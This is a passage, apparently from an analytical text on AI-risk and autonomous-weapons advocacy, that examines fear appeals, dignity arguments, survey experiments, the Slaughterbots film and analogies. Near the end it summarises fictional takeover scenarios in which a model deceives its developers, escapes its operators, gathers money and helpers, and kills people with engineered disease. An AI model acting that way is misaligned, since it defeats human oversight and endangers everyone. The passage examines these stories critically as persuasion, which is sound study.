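The line about civilians conveys the severity of the threat, since innocent people will die, but it does less to make readers feel susceptible to it. Someone in a country at war may well feel at risk, but a voter in Toronto has little reason to expect an attack by an autonomous weapon. For most of the campaign's audience, the message is about harm to other people, and the health experiments rarely tested messages of that kind.

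Human Rights Watch's line adds a deadline. In 2013 the deadline supported efficacy, because it implied that a ban would still work if states acted quickly. But it loses force with every year that passes without a treaty. In Witte's example, a person who has given up on preventing skin cancer thinks "it's too late for me". People who heard the deadline in 2013, and heard in November 2026 that states had no time to lose, might reasonably wonder whether time had already run out.

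The demand for a ban specifies what must be done and who must do it. States preemptively banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, which is some evidence that such bans can work. But a ban has to be enforceable, and Rosert and Sauer note that governments doubt whether anyone could verify compliance with rules on autonomous weapons. The slogan "ban killer robots" does not address that doubt. It also gives individual listeners nothing to do, a gap the campaign has tried to fill with social media and video clips for the public. Tens of thousands of experts and public figures signed open letters supporting the campaign's goals.

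The second example is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published in May 2023. The organisation wrote that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

"Extinction" conveys as much severity as a word can. It also implies that every reader is susceptible, although the sentence gives no probability, date or account of how it would happen. "Mitigating" presupposes that people can reduce the risk, which provides a little response efficacy, but the sentence doesn't identify any measure for doing so. "Should be a global priority" leaves out who would have to act. The sentence therefore gives readers nothing to do beyond agreeing with it. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published two months earlier, was much stronger in this respect because it made clear who was supposed to do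 what.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is itself a fear appeal. "It" is artificial superintelligence. "Everyone dies" conveys both the severity of the threat and the reader's susceptibility to it. The first half of the title implies the remedy, that nobody should build it. Most readers will probably also infer that people will survive if nobody does, although this does not strictly follow from the title.

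The word "anyone" makes efficacy harder to establish, because if a single laboratory anywhere can kill everyone, a remedy must stop every laboratory. A reader who doubts that governments could enforce a worldwide prohibition may conclude that nothing will help, and on Witte's model that reader is likely to avoid the subject. But the danger in the title begins only when someone builds the machine. Until then, the task is to restrain companies, which governments have at least attempted before, not to defeat a superintelligence. An advocate who explained this would supply the kind of information that Bigsby and Albarracín found to matter.

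### Death by algorithm

Most people who hear about autonomous weapons don't expect to be their victims, so campaigners also appeal to moral emotion on behalf of others. Their central claim is that a machine that decides to kill a person violates human dignity. A soldier can understand that he is about to end a life, and may decide not to. In the words of Frank Sauer, "a machine taking a human life has no conception of what its action means". On this view, the victim dies as an object or a data point, unable to appeal to the attacker's humanity, which is wrong even if the machine hits the intended person.

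Campaigners also use the broader term "digital dehumanisation" for machines that reduce people to data and then act on it. "Dehumanisation" normally describes how people treat an enemy or a minority, so the phrase carries over the condemnation of such treatment. It also extends the objection beyond weapons to other systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This may bring in allies, but it makes the special wrong of autonomous weapons harder to identify, because a human drone pilot also relies on a person's data when attacking a target that an analyst picked from phone records.

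Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to put dignity at the centre of its case. In their view, the argument that machines can't distinguish civilians from combatants may become obsolete as the technology improves, whereas an argument from dignity would hold however accurate the weapons became. They also expected the public to react more viscerally to the dignity argument and to reject the weapons more sharply. Because that argument locates the wrong in the absence of a human decision, it also fits the rule they recommended, which was to require human control instead of banning a category of weapon that nobody can define neatly.

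Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so he was advising a cause he supports. Readers can assess his first reason by thinking it through. His second is a prediction about how people will respond. He and Rosert based it on a comparison of campaigns and on other scholars' arguments, not on an experiment.

### Error, responsibility and dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, provided some evidence on that prediction. In June 2022 they asked 999 US adults to imagine a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp in a village with a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot would choose the target, or with an autonomous drone, whose program would choose it. Respondents said which they preferred. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the story,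 with about 200 people in each:

- no information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents
- the same risk for both drones
- the same risk, plus officers who would answer for unlawful deaths
- a modestly higher risk for the remote-controlled drone
- a much higher risk for the remote-controlled drone

Only 7% of respondents who read nothing about risk chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when respondents read that the risks were equal, and rose another tenfold when the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians. Starting from 7%, these odds ratios correspond to about 13% and then about 60%. The larger difference in risk did not raise the odds further by a statistically significant amount. This suggests that a substantial minority would refuse the autonomous drone even if it were much safer for civilians.

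The accountable officers made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose the drone.

Rosendorf and colleagues studied dignity differently, by sending participants follow-up questions a month after the experiment. The 836 who replied said how far they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. A third question concerned a machine for executing prisoners. People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many seemed willing to set their concern aside if it was even modestly more accurate. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference between the two drones in terms of dignity.

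These results count against Rosert and Sauer's second reason, but less than they first appear to. The researchers varied the facts about error but only measured attitudes to dignity, so they compared the effect of a message with the strength of a correlation. Nobody in the experiment read an argument about dignity, and it's quite possible that a vivid paragraph on it would have moved people who had never considered the matter.

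Rosendorf and colleagues told some respondents that the autonomous drone made fewer mistakes, which reassured them and increased support for it. The researchers did not try to frighten anyone, so "Fear of error moved Americans most" is also a misleading summary of the experiment. Another sample of 300 people, who were not given this information, estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at an average of about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the other. A campaigner who warns such an audience about errors tells many of them what they already believe. The experiment shows how quickly opposition based on that belief could disappear, which was Rosert and Sauer's first reason for preferring appeals to dignity.

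Respondents had to choose one of the two drones, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would support a treaty. Some of their written comments also suggest that "dignity" may be the wrong word for a concern they have. One wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands". In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% considered it less ethical for a program to kill someone than for a human pilot to, though most saw no difference in dignity. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, about 66% of those who opposed the weapons said the weapons would cross a moral line. Campaigners who talk about human decisions and compassion may therefore reach people who are unmoved by appeals to dignity, even though the argument is much the same. Rosendorf and colleagues recommend a balanced combination of moral arguments and arguments about accidents.

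### Whether a weak persuader can be a sound argument

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Whether it convinces many people is a separate matter. The dignity argument can be set out as follows:

1. It violates a person's dignity to kill them by a process in which nobody recognises them as a human being whose life has value.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, nobody recognises that person in this way.
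3. Therefore autonomous weapons that kill people violate their dignity.

The conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. Artillery crews often fire at people they never see, and if their shells do not violate anyone's dignity, the first premise is too strong. An advocate might reply that the crew at least decided to fire at those people, or might accept that some artillery fire is undignified too. A critic of the second premise could argue that the commander thinks about the value of human life when activating the weapon. An advocate can reply that she doesn't know whom it will kill. Other critics object that "dignity" is too vague to settle such cases, or that it makes no difference to the victim who or what fires the missile.

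The 71% who saw no difference in dignity had not read the argument or its objections, and a majority can be wrong about a moral question, so their answers do not settle the debate. The accuracy argument persuades more people, but it depends on how the machines perform. An autonomous drone that mistook fewer civilians for fighters than human pilots do would undermine it.

Public opinion matters to one legal argument. The Martens Clause, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and advocates of a ban cite opinion polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate those dictates. Lawyers disagree about how to interpret the clause. But anyone who uses polls this way also has to accept unfavourable ones, and Rosendorf and colleagues' results suggest that the public conscience is quite sensitive to error rates.

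### Extinction and present harms

Critics of the pause letter worried instead that fear distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total.

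Hoes and Gilardi ran the first experiment with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate harms, the third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

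Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third, the estimate was an increase of 0.11 points, and the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A drop as large as the earlier one is therefore unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

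Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about equally. In Witte's terms, the extinction appeal seems weaker on susceptibility than on severity. The equal impact ratings are odd if taken literally, because extinction would be worse than biased software by any ordinary measure. Perhaps people use a ten-point scale to show how much something bothers them.

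The experiments answer the charge of distraction only for ordinary readers who have just seen some headlines. Critics are often more concerned about people who have to set priorities. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. A survey respondent can rate both risks highly, but a minister with room for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between them. Researchers would have to study agendas and spending to find out whether extinction warnings affect such choices.

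### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the case from his book to about 180 people at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department, put counterarguments to him in a conversation of about 35 minutes. Soares then took questions. The audience could complete the same anonymous survey before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) analysed the answers of the 89 people whose two surveys they could match.

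Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so this was a move of only one range, from 40–60% to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The proportion who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the proportion who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

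The 15 people who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. Among the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but acknowledge that two people are very weak evidence.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched respondents agreed with the statement on global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. These gaps are far larger than the 3-point change during the event. Opinion may have shifted since those surveys, but this audience can't show how a sceptical or indifferent public would respond to the same talk.

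The study also cannot show how much of the change was due to the talk itself, because no comparison group heard a different talk or answered the questions twice without hearing one. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to the speaker for an hour and knew what he hoped to hear, though anonymity would have reduced the pressure. Forty people who completed the first survey were not matched to a second one, and they may have been less impressed than those who were. One of the two authors was also the speaker and had a book to promote, so an independent replication would be useful.

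Kestin and Soares did not ask whether the audience's trust in Soares had changed, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure trust either. A warning could raise people's estimate of a danger while lowering their opinion of the person who gave it. The Harvard survey also had no question about efficacy. Someone whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% might have written to a senator or decided to stop thinking about the subject.

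## Dramatised scenarios

At Harvard, Soares presented an argument and answered objections to it. Advocates also use *dramatised scenarios*, which are invented stories, with characters, about how a harm would unfold, and which their makers present as a possible future. Critics complain that people who warn of AI catastrophe never describe how it would happen, and a scenario is one way to answer them.

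### Absorption, vividness and added detail

Readers following a story want to know what happens next, and they stop to object less often than readers checking an argument for weak premises. Psychologists call absorption in a story *narrative transportation*. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The most absorbed readers agreed more strongly with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, and noticed fewer passages that seemed false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. But Green and Brock mostly measured absorption instead of controlling it, so some readers may have become absorbed because they already held those beliefs.

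Picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did.

Detail makes a scenario easier to picture, but people tend to overlook that it can also make the scenario less likely. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, and judging otherwise is called the *conjunction fallacy*. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a 1982 test of professional forecasters. Some estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the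 two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, even though the first description also covered a break in relations without an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

Suppose a story about autonomous weapons has five steps. An army buys a million small drones, thieves steal some of them, the thieves learn to operate them, the defences around a city fail, and thousands of people die. Suppose also that each step is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole chain is

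0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

An audience that finds every step believable will probably find the story believable, even though it has only about a one-in-three chance of happening. Five more steps of the same kind would lower the probability to about 11%, but might well make the story more gripping.

But 33% is the probability of only one path to the outcome, and there are others. For example, the army itself might use the drones on a city. If there were ten other ways for thousands of people to die in such an attack, each independent of the rest and only 5% likely, the probability of at least one of the eleven happening would be about 60%. Showing that a scenario is improbable therefore does not show that its outcome is improbable. Critics can also understate a danger by dividing it into as many steps as they like, giving each a modest probability and multiplying. Yudkowsky calls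 this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are especially likely to commit it when they forget that success at one step often makes the next easier.

### *Slaughterbots*, scene by scene

The best-known scenario about autonomous weapons is *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes based on an idea by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Space Digital produced it with money from the Future of Life Institute, and it premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017.

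The short film *Slaughterbots* opens with a sales pitch. On stage, the chief executive of a fictional company called StratoEnergetics shows an audience a drone that fits in his hand. The drone recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it and carries a small explosive charge, which it uses to blow open a mannequin's head. He then offers the drones in bulk. Margaritoff (2017), in *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones*, quotes one of his lines: "Just characterize him, release the swarm, and rest easy." The executive says a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city.

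The familiar format of a phone launch lets the film-makers explain the weapon without a lecture and make claims that nobody has to defend. The executive boasts that nothing can stop his drones. When Crowder (2017) asked Russell in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether he agreed, Russell replied that of course a salesman would say that, then added that he knew of no effective countermeasures. Viewers have good reason to distrust the executive, but the rest of the plot proves him right.

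They also see a fictional demonstration, for which the production company generated every drone by computer. Russell (2022) recalls that many of his colleagues in AI thought the presentation was real. He treats their mistake as a sign of how far the technology had come by 2017, though it may equally be a sign of how good the effects were.

The film then cuts to simulated news coverage of an attack on the US Congress by drones from an unknown source. The news format gives this fictional attack the authority that normally comes from reporters having checked the events. Because the film never identifies the attackers, viewers can imagine whichever terrorist or dictator they most fear.

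Next the drones hunt down university students. Common Dreams (2017) describes the victims as students who advocate for human rights, so they are young, unarmed and easy to admire. They also study in peaceful countries, which may make viewers far from any war feel at risk.

At the end, Russell appears as himself. He tells viewers that the film is more than speculation, because it shows the results of combining technologies that already exist, and that there is still time to prevent them. This switch from fiction to testimony lends a professor's reputation to the whole film, but his claim covers only part of it. In the interview with Crowder, he estimated that a wartime crash programme could produce such a weapon in less than two years, which is a claim about engineering, where he is an expert. His expertise is less help in judging whether governments would buy the drones by the million, lose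 control of them and fail to protect their own legislators, because those are questions about institutions.

### Replacing the Terminator

Russell told Crowder that he wanted the film because advocates were failing to explain the danger. A senior US defence official had assured him that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell had never claimed that they would. He feared that they would be used in large numbers, because one person can launch as many weapons as he can afford once a machine makes the decision to kill. In Russell's view, this turns cheap autonomous weapons into weapons of mass destruction.

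The film was meant to replace the image of the conscious, malevolent machine with that idea. Russell reports that stills from it gradually began to replace Terminators in media illustrations. He calls this a "pleasing side effect" but gives no count. He still makes journalists promise not to use a Terminator to illustrate an interview with him. One of them, Danny Fortson, found the request a little ironic coming from the man behind *Slaughterbots*.

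The new picture corrects some mistakes in the old one by showing drones that have no feelings or ambitions, are not humanoid, and kill victims chosen by people. But viewers may now expect autonomous weapons to be palm-sized drones that assassinate people, when most real ones are much larger and many attack vehicles or radars.

The old picture of a robot takeover also came up at the meeting where the film was first shown. India's disarmament ambassador, Amandeep Gill, said that "the robots are not taking over the world". Digital Trends' *‘Slaughterbots’ video is a real plea from scientists to ban killer A.I* presents Russell as disagreeing with him, although Russell also thought the takeover story was nonsense. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

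The film had more than 2 million views within six weeks, and the Future of Life Institute later claimed over 70 million. These figures don't show whether viewers changed their minds. Specialists disagreed about the film's likely effect. In the debate *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?*, Steve Wright, who belongs to the movement for a ban, called it a wake-up call, while his opponent worried that over-dramatic films cause panic where governments need calm discussion.

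### Four assumptions in the plot

Paul Scharre had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. A month after the film came out, he published a reply, which opens on his think tank's website as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought the film worked well as propaganda and failed as an argument, because its production quality hid "its leaps of logic". He agreed that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an essay against a ban, reprints his list of four things that the plot takes for granted:

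- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction
- nobody has an effective defence against them
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks

Scharre judged these assumptions questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful". His list separates the film's plot into claims that a reader can check one at a time. If each were 50% likely given those before it, the whole plot would be about 6% likely, and at 80% each, about 41%. But the third and fourth assumptions concern terrorists, and a government could carry out a massacre even if both were false.

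Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018, in an article that the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length. They cited two examples on mass production: the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone already in production, which came with a launcher for several at once, and a test in which three US fighter jets released 103 small drones that flew as a swarm. Neither quite matches the weapon in the film, because the Switchblade has a wingspan of 0.6 metres and needed a human operator on a radio link, and the drones in the swarm were unarmed. Russell and his co-authors argued that an arms race would make such drones smaller, cheaper and autonomous.

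Scharre had written that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. Russell and his co-authors replied with the example of the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They wrote that Britain had every reason to develop a defence, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. The example shows that a strong motive does not guarantee a quick defence, but it is weak evidence about how hard it is to stop tiny drones with small batteries, which a net or a closed window might block.

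The four estimated that the drones would probably cost terrorists less than a Kalashnikov rifle, and that Islamic State's 2015 budget, which they put at $2 billion, would buy millions if the black market sold them. But the black market could sell millions only if governments or companies had made them and then lost control of them, which is much of what Scharre disputed. The four had a better answer on coordination, which was that a large attack normally takes thousands of trained people and autonomous weapons would remove that requirement.

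The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that a working prototype was already feasible and that mass production was the real barrier. He thought a treaty could stop states and companies from openly making swarms, though it could not stop every small workshop. Scharre told the same reporter that a growing threat would give people more reason to invest in countermeasures. In his last contribution to the exchange, excerpted by CNAS (2018), he observed that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about sociology, politics and how institutions react. It is much easier for a film to show a convincing drone than to show why a defence ministry would order a million of them.

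The academic paper *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* breaks the same scenario into conditions. It argues that drone swarms would become a global catastrophic risk if drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lagged behind, armies adopted swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians, and progress towards general AI was slow compared with narrow AI and manufacturing. It concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war. Far fewer people have probably read the paper than watched the film, but the list of conditions lets a reader who doubts the conclusion see which one to dispute.

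Opponents of a ban use invented histories too. In his Mind Matters essay, Robert Marks asks readers to suppose that a peace movement had stopped the American atomic bomb project and that Germany had then built the bomb first. He pictures swastikas on American flags. His story also depends on several things going wrong in sequence.

### What later events have tested

In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre fired a 3-gram shaped charge, the type of explosive in the film, at a model of a human head and concluded that the injuries would leave very little chance of survival. The test supports the mannequin scene, but Scharre had not disputed that such a charge could kill.

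Three years later the film's makers released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, timed for another CCW conference. Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) noted that critics had called the original unrealistic, but said that "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield" since then. In 2017 the word meant palm-sized drones that kill selected people in huge numbers, but by 2021 the institute was using it for any weapon that uses AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention.

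The institute did not identify the weapon, but Russell's example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate that carries about three pounds of explosive. A 2021 UN report described such drones as having "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya. Russell takes this to mean that the drones acted autonomously, though the quoted words do not establish whether a human chose the targets. Even if the drones did act autonomously, an attack on soldiers by a few of them would contradict the Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years but would not resolve any of Scharre's four doubts.

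The war in Ukraine is better evidence on numbers. Both armies have used small explosive drones on an enormous scale, which makes it hard to call mass production of cheap flying weapons fanciful. However, human pilots have steered most of these drones, whereas Russell had told Crowder that an attacker who wanted tens of thousands would have to make them autonomous. His claim may still be true of tens of thousands launched at once. Both sides have also hung nets over roads, a defence similar to Scharre's chicken wire. The nets stop some drones, but others have killed a great many people.

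The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar contest. In the first week of its war with the United States, Iran launched over 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. The Carnegie analysts judged that the strategy would be viable even if only 10 to 20% of the drones survived, which would mean 200 to 400 of those launched that week. A defence can therefore destroy most incoming weapons and still fail to protect people from the rest, which supports Russell's argument. But the attacker was a state, and its weapons were far larger than those in the film and did not search for faces.

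In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) made a prediction about one part of the film's plot, the use of drones by terrorists. He started from recent attacks, such as one on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones. He expected armed groups to launch more attacks of this kind, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, but thought they were unlikely to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. Nothing in Libya, Ukraine or Iran contradicts him, because armies were the main actors in all three. The film gives no dates, so its supporters can always answer that the events it depicts have not happened yet.

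### Two stories of AI takeover

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for its events. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI models take over more and more of the company's research. In mid-2025 OpenBrain has clumsy software agents. By March 2027 its models write code better than the best human engineers, and that autumn the staff find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee must decide whether to continue or slow down. In one ending it continues, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other it slows down, and control stays with humans, but only a small group of them.

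The story contains many forecasts that anyone can check, such as those for test scores, computing power and company revenue. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the team published early in 2026, found that the quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event the story places two years after publication would arrive after about three years and one month.

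*AI 2027* is no longer purely a dramatic device, because its writers grade its predictions. They risked public failure and then reported that they had been too fast, which gives readers some reason to trust them. No future event could prove *Slaughterbots* wrong in the same way. But the grade covers only the part of the story set in 2025, which is also the least dramatic part. If the forecasts about computing power are roughly right, readers learn something about the speed of progress, but almost nothing about whether a model like Agent-4 would deceive its makers or a committee would vote to continue. Those later events function as fiction until their dates arrive, and an absorbed reader moves from the forecasts to the fiction without noticing.

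The title of AI 2027 can also mislead readers about timing. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for the systems it depicts, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Because a story has to happen in a particular year, readers easily mistake the most likely date for the expected one. The two endings counter this false certainty by showing that the outcome depends on a decision.

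The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about a company called Galvanic and its model, Sable, which escapes its operators, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers not to take these events as a forecast. They argue that the outcome is easy to predict even though the route is hard to predict, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go.

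This disclaimer protects them from the conjunction fallacy, since they don't claim that the whole chain is likely. A hole in Sable's escape therefore doesn't weaken their thesis, but the story doesn't support the thesis either. Physics explains why the ice must melt, but their opponents dispute that anything comparable makes a superintelligence bound to win. The case for that has to come from the book's other chapters. The story can help readers who could not imagine any route to extinction, and if Carroll's experiment is a guide, imagining one will make extinction seem more likely to them whether or not the argument is good.

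### Making a distant risk feel close

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built a program that makes people characters in a scenario, and tested it in two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026). Participants enter details about their lives, and a language model writes the opening of a story in which an event affects them. They continue the story for six or seven minutes while the program suggests phrases that they can accept or ignore. The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, which in the story left the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist doctor. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Neither experiment concerned AI catastrophe or weapons.

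The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert's story on the same subject, and with people who used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. They measured how close the risk felt and what people thought of the policy, in standard deviations:

| Difference made by the personal story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
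| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Personal stories made the satellite and science funding risks feel closer by about the same amount, but changed opinions much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If they are right, scenarios about AI may have become less persuasive as AI has received more coverage. That remains a guess, because the researchers did not vary how firm people's views were.

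*Slaughterbots* and *AI 2027* tell everyone the same story, so the expert's texts are the closer comparison. Subtracting one row of the table from another gives a rough estimate of their effect. Compared with unrelated writing, reading the expert's account of a satellite attack raised closeness by about 0.52 standard deviations. It raised policy support by only about 0.13, which could be chance with some 300 people in each group. A fixed story may make a danger feel much closer to its audience without much increasing support for the law its makers want.

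Participants' comments show that detail can also make a story less persuasive. In the science-funding story, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and criticism. It helped some participants imagine the harm but gave others a specific claim to reject. One person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others wrote that they became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy, or that the story never explained how better cybersecurity would have prevented the attack.

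The researchers asked all their questions straight after the writing, so the study doesn't show how long the effects last. The method doesn't depend on the risk being real, and the researchers warn that someone could use the program to make a manufactured risk feel personal.

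## Analogies with nuclear weapons, landmines and pandemics

Unlike a scenario, which describes an imagined future, an analogy refers to a past that the audience already knows. The choice of past often determines which actions seem sensible. The Rockefeller Foundation recalls that in 1965 officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration argued over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, and many politicians later concluded that giving way to an aggressor invites war. Comparing Vietnam with Munich was therefore already an argument for fighting.

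Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023) and listed the policy questions each one raises. People who think of AI as a weapon of mass destruction ask how to stop it spreading to terrorists, while those who see it as a substitute for labour ask about retraining and compensation. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison leads to a different view of whether the weapons are legal.

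### A test for an analogy

An analogy compares a familiar case, the *source*, with a new one, the *target*. A reader can test an analogy by writing down the source, the target, the relations they share and the inference the speaker draws, and then looking for differences between the two cases that would invalidate the inference.

Counting the similarities and differences between AI and nuclear weapons doesn't help much, because some matter far more than others. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten features that the two share and ten that are true only of AI. Among the differences, the open availability of many AI models greatly affects whether inspectors could keep track of AI, but AI's ability to resemble human intelligence has little to do with it.

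| Source | Target | Shared relations | Inference | Difference that could break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Either might kill vast numbers of people; great powers compete for it; making it takes scarce materials or equipment | An international agency can inspect and limit it | Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it |
| Landmines | Autonomous weapons | Nobody decides on each victim after activation; civilians may die | States can ban it by treaty, even if the largest armies stay out | A mine is a recognisable object, while autonomy is a function that many weapons can have |
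| Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons | Armies are interested before the weapon is in wide use; many people find its way of harming abhorrent | States can ban it in advance | Armies kept their other lasers, but autonomy may be too useful in too many weapons to give up |
| Pandemics | AI catastrophe | The harm crosses borders; preparing takes longer than the emergency allows | Governments should prepare before the public is worried | Past pandemics show roughly how often they happen, and there has been no AI catastrophe |

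A difference between the two things compared can undermine one inference from an analogy without affecting another. For example, the ease of copying an AI model makes inspection harder, but it doesn't make AI less dangerous. Maas writes that an analogy cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for the comparison itself, but an inference drawn from it can be false.

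### Gunpowder, the bomb and Oppenheimer

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (July 2015) cited a description of autonomous weapons as "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms". The analogy is that all three change how armies fight. If the comparison holds, autonomous weapons matter a great deal.

The comparison gives no reason to think the letter's proposed ban would work. No treaty stopped gunpowder, and nine states have nuclear weapons. A general could accept the comparison and conclude that his country should get autonomous weapons first, since countries that adopted firearms late often lost wars to those that had them.

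A week later, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay in Scientific American, connected the letter with the 70th anniversary of the atomic bombings. Its title reflects Russell's argument that cheap autonomous weapons could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb if someone launched enough of them. The argument also depends on a difference between the two. A nuclear weapon needs scarce material and large factories, while someone can build a small armed drone largely from commercial parts. Autonomous weapons are therefore more likely to spread, and states are less likely to be able to control them as they control plutonium.

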